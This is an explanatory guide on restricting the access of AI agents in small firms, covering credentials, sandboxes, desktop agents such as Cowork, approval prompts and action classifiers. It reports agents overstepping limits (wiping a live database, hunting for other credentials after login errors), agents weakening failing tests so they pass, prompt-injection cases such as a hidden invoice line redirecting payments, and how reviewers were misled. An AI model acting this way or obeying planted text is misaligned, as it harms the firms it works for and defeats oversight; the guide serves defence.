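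A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. David C applies the term to language models, but it doesn't fit PocketOS's agent, because nobody tricked that agent into using the token. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives an example of a confused deputy. A firm lets an agent handle purchasing, with access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records show a trusted agent approving the payments, so the fraud takes longer to notice.

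Something similar seems to have happened at Instagram. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a support chatbot there let hackers take over thousands of accounts.

Ambient authority and confused deputies need different remedies. A firm can reduce ambient authority by removing unneeded keys from the places where the agent works. To stop a confused deputy, the system that receives a request has to check the rights of whoever originated the request as well as the agent's rights.

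### Granting access for one task

Suppose an online shop with five staff wants an agent to repair the script that produces its weekly sales report. The owner should first list what the task requires: reading the script, changing it, and running it on sample sales data. "Database access" is too vague for this list because it could mean anything from reading one table to deleting every table. The agent does not need access to the shop's email or payment service, or permission to publish changes to the website.

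The list should cover tools as well as data. In another of Goel's tests, the agent only needed to read and write files, but it also had a tool for running any command and used it in four runs out of ten. Removing the tool prevented this.

Next, the owner creates a separate account for the agent in each service it needs. If the agent uses the owner's login, it has all the owner's rights, and no one can tell from the service's logs which of them took an action. A separate account can have fewer rights, and the owner can close it quickly without locking anyone else out.

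The agent's account then needs credentials, which should cover only the listed actions and, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, expire when the job is complete. Where a service offers only permanent keys, the owner can set a calendar reminder to revoke them. Expiry helps mainly with keys that people have forgotten, like the one at PocketOS. It does not stop an agent from misusing a key that is still valid, since nine seconds was enough to delete a database.

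Access should be read-only unless the list says otherwise. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for agents that manage servers, makes read-only access the default. It also withholds permission to read stored secrets, because an agent with read-only access can use a secret to gain write access. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting data, but an agent that can read the customer list can still leak it if the network limits allow.

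If the agent has to change something, it can often propose the change for someone else to approve. Programmers do this with a pull request, a set of edits that another person reviews before they become part of the main code. The shop's agent could finish its repair this way without being able to alter the working script.

### Keeping test and production apart

Agents can confuse a test system with the real one. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) describes in detail how this happened to a developer in July 2026. The developer, who was reworking a personal website, connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and to fix problems with the database's structure on its own.

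The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this using a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, removing the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the structure from outdated instructions that did not include two of the tables, so those tables no longer existed.

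The site was not critical, and the developer could restore most of its content from backups and other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and traces the account to the developer's Reddit post, so the details come mainly from one person.

The command that wiped the database was called "migrate diff", and "diff" usually means a harmless comparison, so a person glancing at it might well have approved it. With a read-only credential for the live database, the command would have failed even if approved.

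Will Madden of Prisma (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames tools more than agents for such losses. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so the user has to enter an address by hand, and a wrong address can erase a real database. Prisma 8 removes this risk by working without a shadow database. But Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program with the production keys from connecting directly and running any command.

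The test and live databases therefore need different credentials, not just different labels, and the agent should hold only those for the test system. Madden cites another case in which a settings file pointed to production and a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The test system should also contain invented data, because an agent with a copy of the real customer records can still leak their contents even if it can't destroy the originals.

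### Removing the old keys

Once the agent works with its new, narrower credentials, the owner can remove any others it can reach. This step is easy to skip because everything already works, but if a key to the whole account is still in an old settings file, the agent still has access to the whole account.

An owner who deletes a key from a file should also revoke it at the service that issued it, because Git keeps earlier versions of files and the key still works for anyone who has a copy. If another program needs the key, the owner should issue a new one.

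Advice on where to move the keys is inconsistent. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, tells developers in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to keep secrets in environment variables, an encrypted store or a vault service, and never in project files. This keeps them out of files that the agent might send to the model's provider. But Goel's test shows that environment variables are a poor place for secrets when an agent can run commands. A vault is safer if the agent's own account cannot open it.

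The most thorough solution is to let the agent request an action without holding the key. In Podala Narasimha's design, a separate program holds the key and carries out only the requests its rules allow. Madden describes a planned Prisma service that would change a production database on request, so neither the developer nor the agent needs an administrator's key. A small firm would not build such a system but can choose services that offer one.

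### Reading a stranger's text

In 2023 Willison described the most dangerous kind of prompt injection as privilege escalation, the security term for gaining powers one was not given. The rule that David C relayed is meant to prevent this by giving an agent that reads a stranger's text only the stranger's privileges.

Podala Narasimha applies a similar limit to users. An agent acting for an employee may do only what both the agent's account and the employee are allowed to do. The rule for strangers adds a third set of permissions. If A, U and S are the sets of actions allowed to the agent, the user and the stranger, then after reading the stranger's text the agent may perform only the actions in all three sets (A ∩ U ∩ S).

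Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to deal with an email from a supplier. The bookkeeper and the agent's account can both look up every invoice and prepare payments. The supplier may only submit invoices and ask about its own. After opening the email, the agent could look up only that supplier's invoices and could not prepare a payment. Hidden instructions in the email would then get the supplier only what it could already get by asking.

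The rule is easiest to follow when the stranger is also the user, as with a shop's customer service agent. *AI Agents Security* recommends giving such an agent the same privileges and view of the shop's data as the customer. The agent can see whether a product is in stock but not how many the shop has.

Limiting privileges is harder when an employee's agent comes across a stranger's text in the middle of a task. The text stays in the prompt and can affect anything the agent does later in that session. The agent's privileges therefore have to stay lowered until the session ends, and the employee needs a new session to continue work that requires higher privileges.

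A firm could instead use one agent to read the mail and another to act on it. OWASP says the second agent should treat the first one's output as untrusted, because a summary can carry the attacker's instructions. If the first agent can pass on only an invoice number, a date and an amount, the attacker has little room to include instructions, although the amount may still be false.

Meta's "Rule of Two", which Podala Narasimha also draws on, is less strict. Without human approval, a session may have at most two of three properties: the agent reads untrusted text, it has access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and it can communicate externally or change things. An agent could thus read a stranger's email and the client files if it couldn't send or change anything, whereas the stranger's rule would also bar it from the client files. The Rule of Two is more practical for a small firm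 because the owner can apply it by switching whole tools on or off. But an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may still do damage, even without access to anything confidential.

### Harm within the permissions

An agent with the correct permissions can still take harmful actions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, and its count can't be used to estimate how often such damage happens, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

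Ordinary permissions specify which operations an account can perform on which objects, but they don't check whether the result makes sense. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers. Its ordinary permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but they can't stop an agent with that permission from setting the number to zero. Preventing that requires a separate rule that checks the content of each request. A shop that lets an agent change prices has the same problem, and could set a minimum price if its software allows.

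Permission rules only catch mistakes that someone has anticipated, and few can detect subtly wrong code. An agent allowed to edit a program can introduce an error that charges some customers the wrong tax, and no permission setting will detect it.

Tests should catch such errors, but the agent can often edit the tests as well. OWASP warns that agents sometimes delete a failing test or weaken it so that it passes. For example, an agent might change a test that compares a total with the correct figure so that it checks only that a total exists. Tests that the same agent wrote are also weak evidence, since they may only confirm what the code already does.

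According to OWASP, the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is checking only the requested change and missing edits to other files. A firm without a programmer can't easily review code, but it can check results. For example, the shop's owner could work out last week's sales by hand and compare them with the new report before relying on it.

### Build systems and permissions that grow

Many firms use a build system, a service that automatically tests new code and often publishes it to the live website. To publish, it needs production credentials. An agent with no credentials of its own can therefore affect production by changing a file that the build system runs. Goel calls this privilege amplification and points out that it works even when the agent is in a sandbox.

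Goel also tested this route with build scripts that sent secrets out. The secrets leaked in all ten runs, and in none after Goel added a step that checked the scripts against a policy. As with the other tests, the setting was artificial, but the results show that permission to edit code can amount to permission to use every key the build system holds.

OWASP lists files that need extra care because they run automatically during installation, testing or publication. The shop can require the owner's approval for changes to these files, and keep production keys away from any stage that runs unreviewed code.

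Some firms also let an agent review changes that outsiders propose to a public project. If this agent can read the firm's secrets, a stranger can try to extract them by planting instructions in a proposed change. OWASP calls this "confused deputy at scale" and advises giving such agents neither publishing keys nor access to secrets they don't need.

Permissions that were right at first can also become too broad. In the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example, the firm checked the agent's access only when it installed the agent, while other agents came to rely on its decisions. The agencies call this growth scope creep. Firms often add access for one job and never remove it.

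Access can also grow without any decision by the firm. OWASP warns that a supplier can change what a tool does after the customer has approved it. The owner should therefore compare the agent's current access with the original list every few months, and after any major update, and remove whatever its present tasks do not need. The agent should never be able to change its own permissions.

### What narrow access costs

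Narrow access takes work to set up and can prevent an agent from finishing useful tasks. When Goel removed the tool for running commands, the agent completed six tasks out of ten instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance. Köpf, Nießen and colleagues report that defences that enforce fixed rules on agents currently reduce the share of tasks agents complete and increase the amount of text the model has to process. But they argue that these comparisons overlook how much more an agent can do without asking a person for approval when the rules already block unsafe actions.

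In a small firm, the person giving approvals has other work, so an hour spent creating a test account may prevent many interruptions later. But that hour is easy to put off, which is why people so often share broad keys with agents. Madden says plenty of developers give agents their production credentials for convenience, especially on small projects.

Narrow access also causes more failed requests, and an overeager agent may respond to a failure by looking for another way in. The PocketOS agent began searching for a token after a credential problem, and the agent in Anthropic's internal log looked for other credentials after a login error. Tight permissions are therefore much less useful if broader keys are still within reach. A firm that has time either to tighten permissions or to remove broad keys, but not both, should remove the keys.

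The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Many small firms will find the limit on tasks too strict, since the tasks they most want to hand over involve customers and money. They can still restrict access, starting with the keys that let an agent delete data, move money or publish. An agent that drafts product descriptions from public information can have looser limits, because the main consequence of a mistake is the time spent correcting it.

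## Desktop agents and the access a sandbox does not cover

Separate accounts and narrow keys are harder to arrange for a desktop agent than for a coding agent. An office worker uses a desktop agent because it can work in the mailbox, shared documents and websites where the worker is already signed in. The agent therefore often starts with much of the worker's own access, which a sandbox around its code does not reduce. Claude Cowork is a good example because Anthropic has moved the sandbox during 2026 and documented what each version isolates.

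### From a virtual machine to Anthropic's servers

Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, at first only for Macs, according to its *Release notes*. The whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. On the disk, it had access only to a folder the user chose and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands run inside it, and a planted instruction or a tired user can get that process to make an exception. Anthropic points out that the first version of Cowork had no such process.

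Pluto Security, a security company, analyzed the local version. Inside the virtual machine, the main service ran with full administrator rights and the firewall had no rules, so containment depended on the virtual machine's outer boundary and on separate network controls. That boundary did not cover the agent's control of the Chrome browser and the screen, which operated on the user's real computer with the user's own cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in to websites.

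Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, along with locally installed extensions, some of which needed to reach other programs on the computer. It then moved most of the work to its own servers. New tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run there since 6 October 2026, and users can't switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. To run new tasks locally, they have to use Claude Code. Team and Enterprise organisations that already use the desktop version can keep it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

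Each cloud session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Code in the sandbox can't reach the firm's network, and its traffic must pass through a proxy it can't reconfigure. The keys to the user's mail and other linked accounts never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers call those services separately. Code that escaped would end up on Anthropic's infrastructure, not the user's computer.

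When a task needs a local file, the session fetches a copy through the Claude Desktop app and processes it on Anthropic's servers. Deleting the session deletes the copy, subject to Anthropic's retention rules. A firm that has promised a client to keep documents on its own machines should resolve this conflict before it connects a folder.

Anthropic acknowledges that the move to the cloud did not reduce what the agent can read or do with the access its user has granted.

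### Connected folders and accounts

A cloud session can use Cowork's file tools only in folders the user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. Cowork permanently deletes a file only after the user selects "Allow" in a prompt. The prompt doesn't stop the agent from overwriting a file's contents, so it is still safer to use a working folder that holds only copies.

Email and document accounts work through connectors, and the sandbox's network limits don't apply to those. What the agent can do depends on the user's own rights in the service and on the permission the user sets for each tool, such as searching mail or sending it. The effect of a permission also depends on the session's approval mode, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out:

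| Tool permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs, unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

"Needs approval" is a misleading name in Auto mode, which Anthropic is making the default on every plan except Enterprise. A connector may not mark its email-sending tool as destructive, because sending an email deletes nothing. If the user has set that tool to "Always allow", a message could go out without a person or a model checking it. "Always ask" is safer, but it covers only that tool, and the agent may be able to get the same information through another tool. "Blocked" is the best setting for a tool the task doesn't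 need, because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement.

Connectors can also gain new abilities over time. Until July 2026, Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read. It can now send email, change mailbox settings, and create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint if an administrator consents and turns these tools on. In a small firm, the administrator is often the owner, who may approve the request without checking whether the agent needs that access for its work.

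### Web search and the signed-in browser

Even if a firm sets Cowork's network access to none, text from strangers can still reach the model, because Anthropic's network settings don't cover web search, connectors or the tool that fetches web pages. That tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared. This limit probably makes it harder for an attacker to send data out in a made-up web address, but it doesn't protect against a malicious page that appears in search results.

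The local version was stricter in this respect. When Pluto Security asked it to fetch a page from an unapproved site, the proxy blocked the request. A firm that chose its network settings for the local version should therefore recheck them. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn off web search.

Cowork has two browsers for sites that need clicking or typing. One is built into the desktop app and starts without any of the user's logins. The user can sign in there or import cookies from an ordinary browser. At launch, the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose to include them, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. Anthropic's current instructions, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, describe a list in which every site starts selected. Cowork labels the banking and email sites and puts them at the top, but the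 user has to deselect them to leave them out. Someone who confirms the list without reading it gives the agent every login on it, and those logins remain available in later sessions on that computer.

The other browser is the user's own, which the agent uses through an extension called Claude in Chrome. This gives the agent access to every account the user is signed in to. The extension keeps the agent's tabs in a separate group, but Pluto Security found that the separation is only visual, since those tabs share the user's cookies.

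Both browsers ask before the agent first acts on a site, and a second model compares the agent's actions with the user's request. Some sites are blocked, but not necessarily banks. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult and piracy sites as blocked and says Claude asks permission before opening financial sites. It recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, which would protect a bank login even if the model and its checks failed.

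Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Later tests give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with all safeguards running, no attack in the company's newer test set succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But Willison questioned whether anyone can build such a product safely, and a low success rate for known attacks does not settle that when the browser is signed in to a firm's accounts.

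### Extensions and scheduled tasks

A local extension is a program on the user's computer that gives the agent more tools, such as one for querying the firm's stock database. It runs outside Cowork's sandbox, with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. A plugin can bundle such extensions with connectors and written instructions, so one click may add several kinds of access.

Anthropic reviews the extensions in its directory and advises against installing others without careful checks. On Team and Enterprise plans, a firm that manages its computers centrally can disable all local extensions. A firm without central management has to rely on a rule, such as requiring the owner's agreement before anyone installs an extension. It can also test a new extension on made-up data first.

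Scheduled tasks add no new access because they have the same tools as an ordinary session. However, they run in the cloud, possibly while the user is asleep and the computer is off. If a task uses a local folder, the computer must be awake, but nobody needs to be at it. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* says that when the user has set a tool to "Always ask", a task may wait or finish without that tool. This can be irritating for a weekly report, but it is the right result when the tool sends messages to customers.

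A task that reads the inbox every morning also lets anyone who knows the address put text in front of the agent when no one is watching. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that use sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. A morning summary fits that advice if the task can read mail but can't send it.

### Direct control of mouse and keyboard

Anthropic added screen control, which it calls computer use, to Cowork in March 2026 and still offers it as a beta. The agent works from screenshots, and no sandbox separates it from the user's applications.

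Approving an application lets the agent do whatever the user can do in it. The limits on connected folders don't apply, and neither does the deletion prompt. Suppose a user connects one folder of photographs, then approves the computer's file manager so that the agent can rename them. Through the file manager, the agent can also open, change or delete the user's other files.

Cowork still provides some protection. It asks the user before the agent uses each application, blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, and lets the user block others. It also scans for signs of prompt injection, and in Auto mode the automated check can look at the latest screenshot. Most of these protections rely on a model recognising a problem. The app blocks are firmer, but if the agent clicks a link in an approved email program, the link can still open in a browser the user never approved. Anthropic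 can keep Claude from seeing that window but can't stop the window from opening.

The screenshots can contain anything visible in the approved applications, including a customer's medical note or an employee's salary. Most small firms can leave computer use off, because connectors and a browser cover most office work. If an agent can only operate an old accounting program through computer use, running the agent in a separate computer account without access to the firm's other files would restore some of the isolation a sandbox provides.

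### Sorting invoices from email

Suppose a joinery firm with eight staff receives sixty invoices a month by email. The office manager asks Cowork to save each one in a folder, enter the supplier, amount and bank details in a spreadsheet, and pay whatever is due through the bank's website. The agent needs access to the mailbox, the folder and a browser signed in to the bank's website.

An attacker sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent that the firm's timber supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent reads text from outside the firm and can also move money, which meets both of Anthropic's conditions for a successful injection. The model or one of the checks may well catch the attempt. If they miss it and the bank requires no further confirmation, the firm's payment goes to the attacker.

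The manager could keep the agent from taking consequential actions by blocking the connector's tools for sending and changing mail, turning off the browser and computer use for this task, and connecting only one empty folder. The agent could still read every invoice and fill in the spreadsheet, but she would make the payments herself. The planted line could still produce a false entry in the spreadsheet, and she could lose money if she copied that account number into the bank's form. She should therefore pay the account already saved for that supplier and telephone about any change. She should also remove other connectors from the session and keep the sandbox's network access off, since one open route is enough for a leak, as the upload through Anthropic's own address showed.

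Alternatively, she could keep the agent from reading untrusted content. She would enter the invoices in the spreadsheet herself, and the agent would prepare payments from that spreadsheet without access to mail or the web. An attacker's email would then never reach the agent. Moving invoices from known suppliers into a folder for the agent would still expose it to untrusted content, because outsiders wrote those documents too, and an attacker may control a supplier's mailbox.

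For this firm, taking away the actions is the better choice because it prevents the agent from paying the wrong amount. An agent that reads only trusted figures can still pay £4,300 instead of £430 by mistake. The agent would still do the tedious part of the job, and the manager would spend perhaps half an hour a month making payments that she ought to look at anyway.

Anthropic gives similar advice, though its marketing is less cautious. It strongly advises against using the browser to manage financial accounts, handle contracts or open work accounts with sensitive company data, which would rule out much office work. Yet in announcing the built-in browser, it suggests collecting invoices from a vendor's portal and mentions working through an inbox as a use for Claude in Chrome. Microsoft also promotes its agent with the example of fetching an invoice. A login that can view invoices but can't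 change or pay anything would suit that task.

### Why the office worker cannot be the main safeguard

Anthropic gives this example of a command an agent might propose during an office task: `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`. It deletes every file in the current folder and its subfolders whose name ends in ".tmp", usually temporary files. Without the ".tmp", the command would delete every file there. Even the original command would do far more damage in the wrong folder. A person who doesn't know this notation can't see either problem, so their clicking "Allow" adds no protection.

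Anthropic asks Cowork's users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned. That is reasonable advice for someone at the desk, but it is less useful when Cowork runs several tasks at once or continues after the user has closed the laptop. When Pluto Security tested giving Cowork tasks from a phone, the agent asked for folder access five times in one session. The phone showed the folder's name but little about what the agent would do there.

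Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, written for the university's staff and students, contains two kinds of rules. Some depend on a person noticing trouble during the task, such as stopping Claude when the work seems to expand. Others limit the agent's access beforehand, such as keeping financial records and passwords out of connected folders. A small firm should put most of its effort into limiting access, because those rules still work when people are too busy to watch the agent.

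An office worker can be a good judge of things other than commands. The joinery firm's manager, for example, knows whether £4,300 is a plausible timber bill and whether an email to a customer has the right tone. Asking for her approval is useful when the prompt shows a recipient, an amount or a finished message, but commands need a boundary that doesn't depend on her approval.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenWork

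OpenAI's current desktop agent is ChatGPT Work, which replaced a product called ChatGPT agent. On the web and on phones, it runs in the cloud and can't directly open files on the user's computer. In the desktop app, the user can choose to run it locally, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, but OpenAI may still store messages and task details in the cloud.

By default, a local session can read and edit files in its workspace and asks for approval before doing more. According to OpenAI, the user can let a second model review those requests or grant full access. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* cites a deleted home folder, where a Mac keeps the user's personal files, as a reason to refuse full access.

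ChatGPT Work has the same kinds of routes past the sandbox as Cowork. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes separate plugins for desktop applications, a built-in browser and the user's signed-in Chrome. One especially useful limit is that screen control can't operate terminal programs, where the agent could type a command that the sandbox would have stopped. It also can't sign in as an administrator or approve the computer's security prompts.

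OpenAI also offers a cloud browser, separate from the user's own. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the user's password goes straight to that browser and never reaches the model. This protects the password, but an agent in a signed-in session can still misuse the account. ChatGPT Work can also start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can trigger the agent by sending an email. Permissions and approval requirements still apply to such tasks, and a firm should tightly limit what these tasks can do.

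Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a different product from Anthropic's Cowork, runs in a cloud sandbox under the user's identity, according to the security company PromptArmor. It works with Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint within the user's existing permissions, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. If a firm lets every employee open every SharePoint folder, each employee's agent can open them all too. The agent asks before taking sensitive actions, and Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* gives sending an email and posting in Teams as examples.

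Copilot Cowork's browser tasks run on the user's computer, in an Edge browser signed in to the work account. futurework.blog's *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026) notes that they don't work in private windows or guest profiles, which lack the user's logins. After a first consent notice, Microsoft applies permissions for each site and each action. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, its audit log records every browser task, so a firm can at least find out afterwards which tasks the agent started.

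OpenWork is an open-source agent that can control Mac applications. A firm can inspect its code, but inspecting it does not narrow the agent's access. The user grants the agent macOS permissions to record the screen and to operate other programs. The agent captures only the selected application window, and the user can pause it or take over.

OpenWork's instructions are inconsistent about what happens next. *Work in desktop apps* tells the user to approve an application window, while another version says that there are no further approval prompts, and that a new message can start another task without one. A firm can find out which applies by giving its installed version a harmless task in an application the agent has not used before. If no prompt appears, the two macOS permissions are in effect the only approval the agent needs, and the firm should turn them off between tasks.

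## What human approval and automatic checks catch

An action that the sandbox and the agent's permissions both allow will run unless a further check stops it. The agent can ask its user for approval, or a second AI model, called an action classifier, can allow or block the action without asking anyone. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default in Claude Code, arguing that it catches more dangerous actions than users do. Anthropic's evidence supports this for users who click through hundreds of prompts, but is much weaker for users who read a few prompts carefully.

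### Why people stop reading

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude asks them to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

Attentive users might also approve 97% of requests, because most proposed commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex doesn't get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Users may also reject a plan because it is bad programming, not because it is dangerous. Still, the 39% suggests that people do read and object when a request comes once per task and they can understand it.

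Users' own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people don't like to admit this. One interviewee objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

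Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products' prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

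Sometimes even a full description of an action would not be enough for a person to judge whether to approve it. Attaching a spreadsheet to an email is harmless unless the agent copied the payroll into it ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem that adds to the old one of inattention. Researchers had already found that few people read the permission screens of phone apps, and that people accept familiar-looking consent notices out of habit.

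### Standing approvals

Users who tire of prompts can click "don't ask again" or use a settings file to list commands the agent can run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs scripts. Such a rule lets the agent run any script it writes, as a broad exception to the sandbox does.

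Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom had approved every command beginning with "python". One settings file gave permanent approval for starting another copy of Codex without its usual restrictions.

Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, so someone who switches to manual mode to supervise a risky change may never be asked about commands that the classifier would have checked. Before switching, the user should delete any rule that covers an interpreter or the whole shell.

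### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

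The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

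The artificial setting probably made the testers do worse. They were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and less sense of what was normal in the project. A business owner who sees a command to delete the customer database has more reason to stop. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. Tiredness may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

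The test also suited the classifier because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real losses come from commands that would be fine in a different folder. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study.

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that did better in it, and benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. These interests are a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the difference between 143 and 937 is too large for modest changes in the study's design to reverse. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

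People did much better in an independent experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions.

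Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were too few to cause much fatigue. The unwanted actions were also milder than deleting a database, and a participant might reasonably have welcomed some of them. The 60% therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's 13.6%, but it suggests that people's performance depends heavily on what they are shown and how often.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to review every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about, all of which a "never" rule would have blocked.

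### How an action classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, without a check by its classifier. The edits are exempt on the assumption that the user can review them later in the project's saved history. The classifier normally checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside that folder.

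The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It removes the tool results so that instructions planted in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly, and a separate scan checks the results for such instructions before the agent reads them. Without the tool results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

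The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules, including rules on destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security settings and skipping a review. It also checks what the user asked for. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" should not count as permission to delete a batch of them.

The decision has up to two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and may allow the action.

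The second stage greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. If nearly all the calls were harmless, that is a drop from about 850 blocked calls to about 40. But on a set of real overeager actions, the second stage raised the miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that the check allows) from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

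Anthropic has a practical reason to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. With many more false alarms, users would soon be answering prompts again.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. This approach requires few reviews, but it doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the wrong files inside its workspace. OpenAI's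 testers also misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's 17% miss rate, published in March 2026, comes from 52 actions that its employees had refused at the time or that someone had flagged afterwards. That is about 9 misses, and the sample is too small to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%, and a true rate at either end could plausibly have produced 9 misses.

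The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic collected the sample. The sample could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may also be worse at catching those.

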